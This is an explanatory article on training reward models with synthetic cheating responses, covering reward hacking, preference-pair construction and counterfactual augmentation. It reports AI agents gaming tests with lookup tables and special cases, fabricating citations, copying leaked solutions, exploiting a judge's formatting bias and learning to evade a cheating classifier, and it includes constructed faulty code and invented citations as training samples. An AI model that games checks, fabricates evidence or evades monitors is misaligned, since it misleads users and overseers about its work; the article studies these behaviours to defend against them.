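# Training reward models on synthetic exploits that preserve surface quality

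## What does a reward model do, and why can a well-presented cheat score highly?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use it to train the policy, the language model (a program that generates text) that will eventually answer users. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. When the reward model is itself trained on people's judgements, this process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It lets developers train for qualities, such as helpfulness, that nobody can write down as a formula.

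The reward model's score is only an estimate, and some responses that cheat score highly because they look like good work. One remedy under study is to write such responses and train the reward model to rank them below honest ones. It is much less certain whether the model will also rank cheats that were missing from the training data below honest responses.

### From pairs to scores

Reward models learn from preference pairs. A pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label that marks one as preferred and the other as rejected. (Some datasets add tie pairs, labelled as equally good, to teach the model to ignore how the two differ.) The label comes from a human rater or from another language model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, describes the usual construction: developers take an existing language model and attach a small layer that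 turns its internal representation of the text into one number. The training rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that one item beats another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(\text{preferred beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference between the scores affects the probability, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Training minimises the loss, −ln P, which is close to zero when the model assigns the labelled winner a high probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

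Suppose a user asks whether a certain drug lowers blood pressure. One answer accurately reports that the trials disagree. The other cites a decisive trial that never took place. The reward model scores the honest answer 1.0 and the fabricated one 2.0, but the label marks the honest answer as preferred. These scores imply a probability of σ(1.0 − 2.0), or 27%, that the honest answer is preferred, so the loss is about 1.31. The slope of the loss is −0.73 with respect to the honest answer's score and +0.73 with respect to the fabricated one's. A training step moves against the slope, so it pushes the honest score up and the fabricated score down with equal force. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 73%, the loss would be 0.31 and the slopes would shrink to 0.27 in size.

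Each training step changes the reward model's weights, which produce the scores of all responses, not just the two being compared. Training on one invented trial can therefore lower the scores of other fabrications, but it can also unhelpfully lower the score of any answer that mentions a trial. The loss also doesn't check whether the label is correct. A rater who never looked up the trial might well have picked the confident, fabricated answer. With the same two scores, the reward model would then have given the rater's choice a probability of 73%, for a loss of 0.31, and training would have widened the fabricated answer's lead.

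### Reward hacking

Once the reward model is ready, its score becomes the policy's training target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective as the policy's average score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting model. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it does not separate gains in quality from gains in score alone.

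An exploit is a response, or a way of responding, that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. A policy is reward hacking when its score rises through exploits while true quality stalls or falls. Early in training, score and quality usually rise together. Stronger optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of response that the preference data hardly covered, where the score is little more than extrapolation. Across studies of several training methods, Wang and colleagues find that the score keeps rising while quality levels off and then declines. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The policy doesn't need to intend to deceive, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well, and using an exploit is often easier than doing the task as intended.

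### Why presentation earns points

Surface quality is what a reader can judge without checking the substance: fluency, length, formatting, tone and apparent support, such as a row of citations. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that these features are partly informative about quality and correlate with one another. People who know their subject often write longer and better organised answers. In ordinary preference data, a spurious attribute (one that merely accompanies the preferred label) can therefore predict the label nearly as well as a causal attribute (one that makes the response better).

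*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in the Skywork collection, a dataset behind many open reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs where only one response used list formatting, the formatted response was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and gave the resulting pairs to people and to four reward models trained on that collection. The models favoured the more structured version in 89.5% of cases. People mostly agreed, so that figure alone doesn't show that the models were wrong. The stronger evidence of error comes from vagueness and jargon, where the models contradicted the human majority more than half the time. The models had learned a strong preference for such features from a slight one in the data. Averaged over five features,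 the presence of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's.

A well-presented cheat can also score highly because checking an answer takes time. A rater can see in a second or two that an answer has six citations, but would need a good part of an hour to check them all. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public who compared answers by AI systems with web search. In a Bradley-Terry model that included features of the responses, longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. The paper also checked, on a smaller sample of some 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. The analysis is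 correlational, so something else about heavily cited answers may have attracted the votes.

Expert raters behave differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyses two sets of comparisons in which researchers judged answers to scientific questions and had access to the cited sources. In the larger set, a one-standard-deviation lead in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a more varied set of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In the smaller set, experts also marked down answers whose inline citations did not match the reference list. These raters had both more expertise and more access to sources than the Search Arena public, so we can't tell which of the two protected them. Language models that act as judges don't have access to the sources. When Hou and colleagues ran four of them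 on the same pairs, two strongly favoured longer answers, while a third, trained specifically as a reward model, showed almost no preference for length and marked down answers with many citations. Surface quality therefore commonly affects judgements, but the direction and strength of the effect vary between graders.

### Copied, test-gamed and fabricated responses

Padding an answer with lists is a crude exploit that a developer can find by counting lists. A surface-preserving exploit is harder to find because its surface quality matches that of a good, honest response. Exploits that work the same way form a family.

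A response in the copied family presents existing work as original. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to read 50 research documents written by language models, assume plagiarism and look for the sources. The experts found that 24% of the documents reproduced an existing method step for step or borrowed heavily without credit, and the source papers' authors confirmed these cases. In an earlier study, reviewers who weren't told to look for plagiarism had rated machine-written proposals as more novel than human ones. Two of the four sample proposals published with that study were among the copies. These results show how well a copy can read to someone who isn't looking for one, though Gupta and Pruthi did not test whether any reward had produced the copying.

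A test-gamed response passes the tests its author can see without doing the job those tests are meant to check. In software, developers often give a coding system visible tests to work against and hold others back for the final evaluation. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build a C compiler. One agent ran the visible test programs through a compiler already on the machine, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and submitted a program that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure dropped it because its visible score was lower. Zhao and colleagues found such deliberate exploits rare, and anyone who opened the file would notice the table. Other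 cases are harder to spot. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) defines visible-test overfitting as code specialised to the visible tests, their sample inputs or their expected strings. It describes an agent that added a condition to a date-handling library because a visible test happened to use the default settings, and the added line looks like ordinary program logic.

Responses in the fabricated family rest on invented evidence, like the blood-pressure trial above. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models at different stages of training 900 questions on law, science and medicine. Across the models, the rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training (the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant) and 56.7% after it. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models. Naboulsi also built a small preference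 model that used only surface features of the citations, with no information on whether the works existed. It preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time, chiefly because that output contained more citations. Naboulsi concludes that reward may have caused the fabrication but that the study did not prove it, because the experiments never varied the reward and models that were simply obeying requests for sources would produce much the same figures.

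In all three families, the fault depends on something outside the response. The same research proposal could be original or copied, depending on whether an earlier paper describes its method. A citation is fabricated if the cited work doesn't exist. A special case in a program may be good engineering or a way to game the tests, depending on what the test suite contains. The text reads equally well either way, and a grader that receives only the prompt and the response doesn't have the sources, tests or facts it would need to tell the difference.

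### A small model and its judge

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) documents a policy that drifted into an exploit nobody had planned. Su was training four open models under each of four reward mixtures, sixteen runs in all, for a project on teaching models when to decline a question. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o graded the answers to factual questions, in place of a trained Bradley-Terry model. Its long prompt contained grading rules and the correct answer to each question. An answer earned a reward of 1 if GPT-4o graded it as correct and 0 otherwise.

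In one run, Su trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion parameters, only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. Little changed for about 400 steps. Then the share of answers the judge accepted rose sharply. It also rose on SimpleQA, a question set outside the training data, from about 5% to about 95% on the training curve. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge accepted only 31.3%, a difference the post does not explain. Only 6.7% of the answers in that sample contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% before training. Matching on words is a rough test that misses correct paraphrases, but 85% of the answers the judge had accepted failed it, and the highest figure Su lists for any other run is 33%.

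The look of the answers had changed. On HotpotQA, 59% of them had headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. They were also longer and used more bullet points and bold type. The judge's grading was consistent. When Su had it grade the same SimpleQA answers five times, the totals differed by at most about two points.

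To separate format from content, Su had GPT-4o add headers and bullets to several models' answers without changing their meaning, then graded them again. The untrained model's share on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The exploiting policy's share on HotpotQA fell from 50.7% to 46.7%, as expected if it had already found the layout the judge scored highest, but its share on SimpleQA rose by 10 points, about as much as the others. GPT-4o has far more factual knowledge than a model of the policy's size and may have added correct facts to the answers, and Su gives no reference-match figures for the rewritten versions. The test therefore makes a formatting bias likely but does not isolate its size.

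Su's policy over-formatted its answers, so counting headers would have identified the run. That count would not have caught an exploit that preserved surface quality. The judge accepted wrong answers even though its prompt contained the correct one. Su later used a five-line prompt to ask the judge only whether the two answers meant the same thing, and has not seen the behaviour since, over many more runs. But the behaviour had appeared in only one of the original sixteen runs, so its absence is modest evidence that the new prompt fixed it.

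## How are well-presented cheating responses made for training?

Developers take an honest response, choose a fault such as an invented citation, and have a language model write a version that contains the fault but reads just as well. Because they chose the fault, they can label that version as worse without depending on raters to notice the error.

Collecting cheats that arise without encouragement can be slow. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the small open model Qwen3-8B solve programming problems with a test file it could not change. When the prompt said that a program could simply recognise the example inputs and print the expected outputs, the model took a shortcut in about 22% of attempts. Without that permission, it did so in only 37 of 4,000 attempts (0.9%).

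### From an honest response to a preference pair

The honest response has to be right because the faulty version copies everything in it except the part that changes. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) used the recipe to write 784 pairs of answers to questions about law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and the honest answers, working from model-written examples and existing legal benchmarks.

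The next step is to choose the fault, which must be specific enough for someone to check. Liu and colleagues used eight faults, including citing a court case that does not exist, leaving out one element of a legal test, and deleting words such as "likely" so that a qualified conclusion became a certain one. Somebody has to think of each fault in advance, unless a search program finds it.

A language model then rewrites the honest response. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to keep the length and structure and introduce only the chosen fault. Rewriting has an advantage over asking for a new answer, and the training rule shows why. A reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum, r = w · h, where h is a list of numbers representing the prompt and response, and w holds the weights. With the Bradley-Terry loss, one training step changes the weights by

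$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1-P)\,(h_{\text{preferred}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$$

where η is the step size and P is the probability the model already gave to the correct label. Any feature with the same value in both responses cancels out. Any feature that differs gets a push, whether or not the developer meant it to differ. If the rejected responses are also slightly longer, the same step that lowers the weight on fabrication lowers the weight on length. (The layers underneath change too, and for them the cancellation is only approximate.)

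Someone must then confirm that the rewritten answer is worse, and worse only in the intended way. Three law students, supervised by an attorney, reviewed the legal pairs against six criteria:

- the question is realistic;
- the honest answer is correct;
- the intended fault is present;
- no unrelated fault has crept in;
- length, structure and tone match;
- the faulty answer has no giveaway such as bad grammar.

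The students accepted, revised or rejected each pair, and rechecked the revised ones.

The last step is to attach both responses to the original prompt and mark the honest one as preferred. Developers usually mix these pairs with ordinary preference data so that the reward model keeps rewarding the other qualities of a good answer. In their fine-tuning runs, Liu and colleagues used three or five ordinary pairs for each constructed one.

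### One pair from each family

For a copied response, suppose a school newsletter wants an explanation, in the writer's own words, of why draining a peat bog releases carbon dioxide. The prompt supplies this passage:

> Peat forms where waterlogged ground keeps oxygen away from dead plants. Without oxygen, microbes break the plants down very slowly, so carbon builds up in the soil for thousands of years. Peatlands cover about 3% of the world's land. When people drain a bog, air reaches the peat and the stored carbon escapes as carbon dioxide.

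The honest response explains the process afresh:

Bogs are so wet that little air gets into the ground. Microbes there cannot fully break down dead plants, so the remains build up as peat over centuries. Draining a bog lets air in, so the microbes break down the peat and release its carbon as carbon dioxide.

The chosen fault is to lift the wording and present it as new:

Peat forms where waterlogged ground keeps oxygen away from dead plants. Without oxygen, microbes break the plants down very slowly, so carbon builds up in the soil for thousands of years. When people drain a bog, air reaches the peat and the stored carbon escapes as carbon dioxide.

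Both responses have three sentences and 48 words, and both are accurate. To confirm the label, the developer can count the words in each response that fall inside a run of five or more words that also appears verbatim in the passage. The count is 46 of 48 for the copy and zero for the honest response.

For a test-gamed response, suppose the task is a function that recognises leap years, and the visible tests try 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. Years divisible by four are leap years, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. The honest version implements that rule:

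```python
def is_leap(year):
    """Return True for leap years in the Gregorian calendar."""
    century_exception = year % 100 == 0 and year % 400 != 0
    return year % 4 == 0 and not century_exception
```

The faulty version handles only the exception that appears in the tests:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    """Return True for leap years in the Gregorian calendar."""
    century_exception = year in {1900}
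    return year % 4 == 0 and not century_exception
```

Both functions pass all four visible tests, but the second fails hidden tests for 1800 and 2100 because it wrongly returns True for both years. The two have the same layout, variable name and confident description. A crude cheat would have listed all four inputs with their answers, and a reader would have spotted it at once.

For a fabricated response, suppose a head teacher supplies reports of two trials of a reading programme and asks for a short summary. The honest response is:

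> Evidence for the programme is mixed. Reading scores rose by four points in the Leeds trial (Shaw, 2019), but a larger trial in Cardiff found no change (Reyes, 2021).

The faulty one replaces the inconvenient trial with an invented one:

Evidence for the programme is strong. Reading scores rose by four points in the Leeds trial (Shaw, 2019), and a larger trial in Bristol found similar gains (Harmon, 2021).

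Each response has two citations in the same format. Searching the supplied reports for "Harmon" confirms the label. If the question had been open, with no supplied reports, the developer would search a library catalogue, mainly to check that the invented study doesn't match a real one.

In this pair, the faulty summary is also the more confident one, so a reward model could rank the pair correctly by scoring cautious summaries higher. To prevent this, the training data can also include pairs in which two real trials agree and the faulty summary adds an invented third trial to make the evidence look mixed, so that confidence no longer predicts the label across both kinds of pair.

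A pair that Liu and colleagues published as representative has a similar problem. A tenant asks about defences against eviction and which procedural steps to take. The honest answer has no citations. The faulty one cites *Garcia v. Evergreen Props.*, with volume, page, court and year, and a section of California's civil code. It also omits most of the procedural advice, such as replying to the court on time and attending hearings. A reward model could therefore get this pair right by penalising the missing advice, or citations in general, without learning anything about whether the case exists.

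### Other sources of rejected responses

An earlier method produces polished bad answers by changing the question rather than rewriting an honest answer. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to alter a user's instruction slightly and then write a good answer to the altered version. They used that answer as the rejected response to the original instruction. If the user asks for the causes of a war, for example, the rejected response might be a well-written essay on its consequences. The response is polished because the model was asked to write a good answer.

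The researchers used these pairs to train a language model as a judge that explains its reasoning before choosing a winner. One round of training raised the judge's score on RewardBench, a standard test of preference judgements, from 75.4 to 83.8. When they asked directly for a bad answer instead of altering the question, the score was 80.7. But the bad answers made by altering the question all fail in the same way, by not answering the original question. The data contains no invented evidence or gamed tests unless someone adds them, so it is better seen as a forerunner of exploit training than as an example of it.

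For AI agents, which work through many steps and call on outside tools, the rejected item is a whole trajectory, the record of messages, tool calls and results. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 trajectory pairs, and proposes the same method for making training data. Ordinary runs by several models supply 70% of the trajectories, both good ones and natural failures. Language-model edits supply 22%, and rule-based edits, such as dropping a budget limit or swapping one item for a similar one, supply the other 8%.

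The edits come closest to surface-preserving exploits. Wang, Hu and colleagues took the highest-scoring trajectories and changed only the agent's text, leaving the recorded tool calls and results intact. In an edited trajectory, the agent might search correctly for flights but recommend one that breaks the user's updated limit. Because the search still looks diligent, a grader has to compare the recommendation with the conversation to find the fault. The researchers discarded edits that accidentally contradicted the tool results, changed the user's request or left a telltale difference in length or format.

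Each source has a drawback. Natural failures are realistic, but many are honest mistakes rather than exploits, and they can differ from the good trajectory in many ways. Rules produce a known fault every time, but a reward model may learn to recognise the patterns a rule leaves. Edits closely match the original but contain only the faults the developer requested.

Another method is to ask agents to cheat and keep the attempts that work. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) did this with tasks in which an agent types commands into a computer and a program called a verifier checks the result. They took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and told agents to look for ways to pass the verifier without doing the intended work. More than 40,000 trials produced 395 candidate tasks. After further trials, automated classification and manual spot-checks, they confirmed that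 agents could cheat on 331 of them.

The resulting dataset has 3,632 confirmed exploit trajectories by three leading models of early 2026. The most common category, with 2,243 trajectories, is the hollow implementation, which passes the tests but contains no real logic. In 1,071 trajectories, the code prints the expected output without computing it. A trajectory can belong to several categories. For comparison, the dataset also has 2,352 honest trajectories from runs without the instruction to cheat. Agents that were told to cheat still solved the task honestly 1,216 times.

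These exploits got past a real verifier, which a written example may not. But they don't come in matched pairs of exploits and honest solutions. Under the cheating prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,027 of the 1,216 honest solutions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 38, along with 1,495 exploits. A reward model trained on the pooled trajectories could do well by recognising Gemini's style. Pairing each exploit with an honest solution to the same task by the same model would prevent this, although most of Gemini's honest solutions would have to come from the runs without the cheating prompt.

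Agents prompted to cheat also mention the cheating in their reasoning. A GPT-5.4 judge that saw the agents' full reasoning separated exploits from honest baseline runs with an AUC of 0.97. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random exploit as more suspicious than a random honest response, so 0.5 is guessing.) The AUC was 0.95 after Bercovich and colleagues rewrote the reasoning to remove mentions of hacking, and 0.92 with all commentary removed. Most of the signal was therefore in the actions, but a developer should still delete the admissions before training, because a policy that isn't asked to cheat may never write them.

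Some unprompted cheating is useful too, particularly for the copied family. In *Maco-RL* (2026), coding agents sometimes found the answers already on the machine during training. One retrieved the official fix for a bug from the project's version history, and another copied a finished function from a leftover build folder. The researchers deleted the leaked material, which stops that exploit without changing the reward model. The recorded trajectories could still serve as rejected examples for settings where nobody can remove every copy.

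Copied answers that arise naturally in training may need editing before they preserve surface quality. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to answer questions from supplied passages and rewarded it for the share of its sentences that the passages supported. A sentence copied from a passage is nearly always supported by it. In one model, the share of copied words rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. If a developer paired these answers with full-length honest ones, the reward model could pick the honest answer just by preferring the longer one.

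### Whether a failed attempt counts

Terminal Wrench kept only successful attempts as exploits. Another 1,441 trajectories under the cheating prompt earned no reward, and some of the agents in them may well have tried to cheat and failed. How a developer handles failed attempts matters a great deal.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 173,561 coding trajectories by Qwen3-8B. On some problems the model could edit the test file as well as its own program. The researchers used one label for every attempted shortcut, including those that didn't work. For example, the model might delete a test that its program failed, but still fail another. A second label marked only successful exploits, where the shortcut got the program past the visible tests but the program failed a hidden set.

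They then trained the same kinds of detector on each label. On problems with editable tests, detectors that read the model's internal states and were trained only on successes ranked attempts with an AUC of 0.133 to 0.650. The same kinds of detector trained on labelled attempts reached 0.962 to 0.998. Each comparison was between trajectories on the same problem, so a detector could not score well by recognising which problems were likely to lead to cheating.

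An AUC of 0.133 is much worse than guessing, and means the detector usually ranked an attempted cheat as less suspicious than an honest trajectory. This could happen because the training data contained 11,003 attempts on editable-test problems, of which only 294 had succeeded. Labelling by success therefore put 97% of the attempts in the same class as honest work, and the detectors learned to treat tampering with tests as evidence of honesty.

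The shortage of positive examples does not fully explain the gap. In a control that used only editable-test problems and matched the coverage of positives, detectors trained on attempts still scored 0.94 to 0.99, while two trained on successes scored 0.44 and 0.18. The gap was much smaller on problems with protected tests, where 79% of the attempts in the training data had succeeded, so labelling by success does the most harm when most attempts to cheat fail.

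This experiment trained a monitor on real agent trajectories, not a reward model on preference pairs, so its figures may not carry over. But the same mistake is easy to make with pairs. If a developer marks a response as rejected only when its cheat succeeds, failed cheats will end up in tie pairs with honest failures, or even as preferred responses. It would be safer to pair a failed cheat with an honest failure on the same problem and prefer the honest one. Otherwise a policy could keep trying exploits without penalty until one worked.

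### Checking the pairs

Hidden tests alone can't confirm that a program is test-gamed, because honest mistakes can also fail them and some shortcuts pass. Jiang and colleagues kept 12 hidden tests for each problem, and 150 shortcuts on protected-test problems passed them. They therefore gave a GPT-5.4 judge the code, the tests and the results together. In one screened batch of 41,252 trajectories, the judge classified 16,490 as shortcuts and 8,354 as honest but wrong. A second model agreed with the judge about whether a trajectory contained a shortcut in 95.9% of a large earlier sample.

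Copying can also be tested mechanically. Pham and colleagues calculate the share of a sentence's words that lie inside long verbatim matches with the source, as in the peat example. This finds copied words, but whether the copying was wrong depends on the instruction. Checking a citation means looking up whether the work exists and then whether it supports the claim.

Asking a language model which response is worse takes less work. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues sampled 15 judgements of each pair and discarded the pair if none agreed with the intended label. Wang, Hu and colleagues likewise kept only pairs whose preference a separate judging pass confirmed. Such filters remove mislabelled pairs, but they also remove pairs whose fault was too well hidden for the judge to find, which are the ones a reward model most needs. A checker that has the source, the hidden tests or a description of the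 planted fault is less likely to discard these pairs.

Human checks help show whether the filter worked. In Plan-RewardBench, two people independently chose the better trajectory in each of 291 pairs. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across task types, where 1 is perfect agreement.

#### Length and format

Across the legal pairs, the faulty answers had on average 1.01 times as many words as the honest ones. But in the 18 training pairs with invented cases, the faulty answers were 36 to 44 tokens longer on average, depending on how the reward model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At most two of these 18 pairs had answers within five tokens of each other in length. Legal citations probably cause this gap, since a string of volume numbers and court abbreviations counts as few words but many tokens.

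Average lengths can also obscure differences in Plan-RewardBench. In six of its seven groups of tasks, the preferred and rejected inputs differ in average length by about 5% or less, but those totals include tool descriptions that both sides share. Without the descriptions, the rejected trajectories in one group of simple planning tasks are about 13% longer. In the remaining group, which has 51 pairs about refusing unsafe requests, the rejected trajectories are more than two and a half times as long as the preferred ones. Developers should therefore compare lengths within each pair and each exploit family, after removing any content the two responses share.

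If people write all the honest answers and one model writes all the faulty ones, the reward model can also learn to predict the label by recognising that model's prose. Having the same model paraphrase the honest answers, without adding faults, would make this harder.

#### Honest responses that look like exploits

If every response containing a quotation in the dataset is a cheat, the reward model will learn to penalise quotation. The dataset therefore also needs honest controls, which are good responses that share the exploit's most visible feature.

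In the peat example, the prompt could instead ask which sentence in the passage explains why carbon builds up, so that a verbatim copy is the right answer and should beat a loose paraphrase. For code, a function that returns the number of days in a month can properly contain the set {4, 6, 9, 11}, because those months have 30 days. The set looks much like {1900} in the leap-year function, but the function containing it will pass any fair hidden test. An answer with several real, relevant citations should beat one that makes the same claims without support.

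Some borderline cases can't be labeled without a rule about what is allowed. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) separates agents that downloaded a project's real source code and submitted it from agents that only consulted it while writing their own version. The task was nominally to write the program from scratch, and the paper treats consultation as the softer and more ambiguous violation. A developer using such cases should state in the prompt what the agent may consult, because otherwise the label depends on a rule that the grader never receives.

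#### A classifier that sees only the surface

The most direct way to test whether paired responses match in surface quality is to train a second classifier on the finished pairs. Its inputs include features such as length, number of citations, formatting and common words, but no sources, hidden tests or facts. If surface quality matches, the classifier should pick the rejected response in unseen pairs no more accurately than chance. With 400 test pairs, guessing would usually give an accuracy between about 45% and 55%. A higher score shows that the pairs contain a cue the reward model could also use.

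The test pairs have to come from different prompts than the training pairs. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) merged eleven public datasets related to reward hacking and found that several reuse one prompt for both cheating and honest responses. A random split can then put the same prompt in both the training and test sets, so they kept all copies of a prompt in the same set. They also recorded whether each cheat was natural or elicited and how its label had been checked, which lets a developer test each kind separately.

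The HackTrace data would fail this test. A simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the final files detected attempted shortcuts with an AUC of 0.953. Not all of that performance came from surface features, because a hard-coded answer is itself a word in the file. But when Jiang and colleagues used the classifier's score as a penalty in training, the policy soon learned to evade it. By step 240, its shortcuts had lost most of their comments, the classifier's AUC on the policy's passing solutions had dropped from 0.96 to 0.14, and 46% of those solutions were cheating again. The classifier had relied heavily on how the cheats were written, which the policy could change while still cheating.

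## What does counterfactual data augmentation teach a reward model?

Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited copies of examples to the training data, changing one chosen property in each copy and as little else as possible. An exploit pair made by rewriting an honest response is one example. Researchers have mostly used the technique to stop reward models from rewarding length, formatting and tone. Those experiments show fairly well how edited pairs affect a reward model's scores, but hardly any include a response that cheats.

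### Causal and spurious attributes

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, give the causal picture in its plainest form. The true reward R* of an answer A to a question Q depends only on the question and the answer's causal attributes C(A), such as accuracy and relevance:

$$R^*(Q, A) = f^*(Q, C(A))$$

Once a reader knows how accurate, relevant and complete an answer is, its bullet points add no information about its quality. A spurious attribute like this can still correlate with the preferred label, but Srivastava and colleagues assume that such correlations are unstable. They might weaken or reverse with different writers or raters, while accurate answers would still be better.

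An attribute can be spurious for one question and causal for another. For example, a table doesn't improve most answers, but if the user asks for a table, an answer without one is worse.

Ordinary preference data often can't show which attribute made one response preferred over another. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove that in the extreme case where quality and length rise in exact proportion, a model that scores length fits the labels as well as one that scores quality. In a milder case, where 80% of the winning responses are longer, a model can get 80% of the pairs right by counting tokens. Fixing this requires adding examples in which the better response is not the longer one, since more data of the same kind would not help.

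### Sensitivity and indifference

A toy reward model shows what two kinds of added pair do. Suppose it computes its score as

$$r = w_a \cdot \text{accuracy} + w_p \cdot \text{polish}$$

where each attribute is either 0 or 1. In the original data the accurate answers were also the polished ones, and training has left both weights at 1. A plain, accurate answer and a polished, false one now both score 1, so the model gives the accurate answer only a 50% chance of being better.

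The first added pair has two equally polished answers, one accurate and one false, and the label marks the accurate one as preferred. Polish cancels out because it is the same in both. The accurate answer scores 1 point higher, so the model gives it a 0.73 probability of being preferred, while the target is 1. With a step size of 1, training raises the weight on accuracy by the difference of 0.27, to 1.27, and leaves the weight on polish unchanged. Pairs like this teach the model to be sensitive to a causal attribute, in this case accuracy.

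The second is a tie pair. Both answers are accurate, one is polished and the other plain, and the label marks them as equally good. For a score gap Δ, the tie loss is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

The polished answer leads by 1 point, so the model predicts 0.73 that it is better, where the target is 0.5. The loss is 0.81, compared with a minimum of 0.69 at a gap of zero. Its slope with respect to the gap is σ(Δ) − 0.5, or 0.23, so training shrinks the gap. The same step size lowers the weight on polish to 0.77. (Srivastava and colleagues' printed formula has an extra minus sign in front of this term, which would reward large gaps, but their text makes the intention clear.)

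After both steps, the plain, accurate answer scores 1.27 and the polished, false one 0.77, which gives the accurate answer a 62% chance of being preferred. Training on more pairs would widen the gap. Training on only the first kind of pair would eventually have put the accurate answer ahead too, but polish would have kept its full weight and could still have determined which of two similarly accurate answers scored higher.

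A real reward model has no single weight for polish, and the added pairs are never as clean as these two.

Counterfactual data augmentation can train a reward model to rely less on a spurious attribute, but only if developers already know which attribute to target. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested it on five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They wrote versions of responses that exaggerated a feature, marked those versions as rejected, and fine-tuned the reward models on the result. The average difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and overall accuracy on RewardBench held steady. Even though the training targeted exactly these features, the models still disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%.

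### Responses borrowed from other prompts

RRM, short for robust reward model, avoids naming any spurious attribute, and it needs no new text. Liu, Xiong and colleagues started with about 700,000 preference pairs. For each prompt they borrowed four responses, the preferred and rejected ones from two other prompts picked at random. They then labelled every possible pair by three rules:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, keep the original label.
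- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie.

The augmentation adds 14 pairs for each original one. In eight of them, a response written for the prompt is preferred to one borrowed from another prompt, and the other six are ties. Half of the borrowed responses were preferred in their original pairs, so many are well written even though they don't answer the new prompt. This puts well-written responses on the rejected side too. In the original data, the preferred response was the longer one in around 60% of pairs, and the added pairs made that split much more even.

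Most of the new pairs are too easy to teach a reward model anything. Liu, Xiong and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model, ran it on a random half of the new pairs, and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the target by at least 0.2. A tie pair with a score gap of 1 would just qualify, because the predicted probability would be 0.73, which is 0.23 above the target of 0.5. The final training set had 2.4 million pairs.

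Their pairwise reward model, built on Google's open model Gemma-2-9B, reads both responses together and picks the better one, whereas a Bradley-Terry model scores each separately. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on Chat-Hard, a category of deliberately difficult comparisons, rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, and Safety rose from 78.5% to 83.9%. Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers suggest that presentation misleads graders less in mathematics and code. That would explain why accuracy on Reasoning didn't improve, but it is a weaker explanation for why it fell.

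The effect on what a policy produces was larger. In best-of-64 selection, the policy writes 64 responses and the reward model picks one. The responses that RRM picked beat GPT-4's answers in 62.8% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, after adjusting for length, while the ordinary reward model's picks won 40.5%. RRM's picks were also shorter, averaging 1,770 characters instead of 2,992.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues also tested a planted artefact. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a random 10% of the preferred training responses, trained both kinds of reward model, and then added the phrase to some of the candidate responses in best-of-N selection. RRM picked responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. Since the method doesn't refer to that phrase, this is fair evidence that borrowed responses can suppress a cue nobody has specified,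 as long as the cue is unrelated to the prompt.

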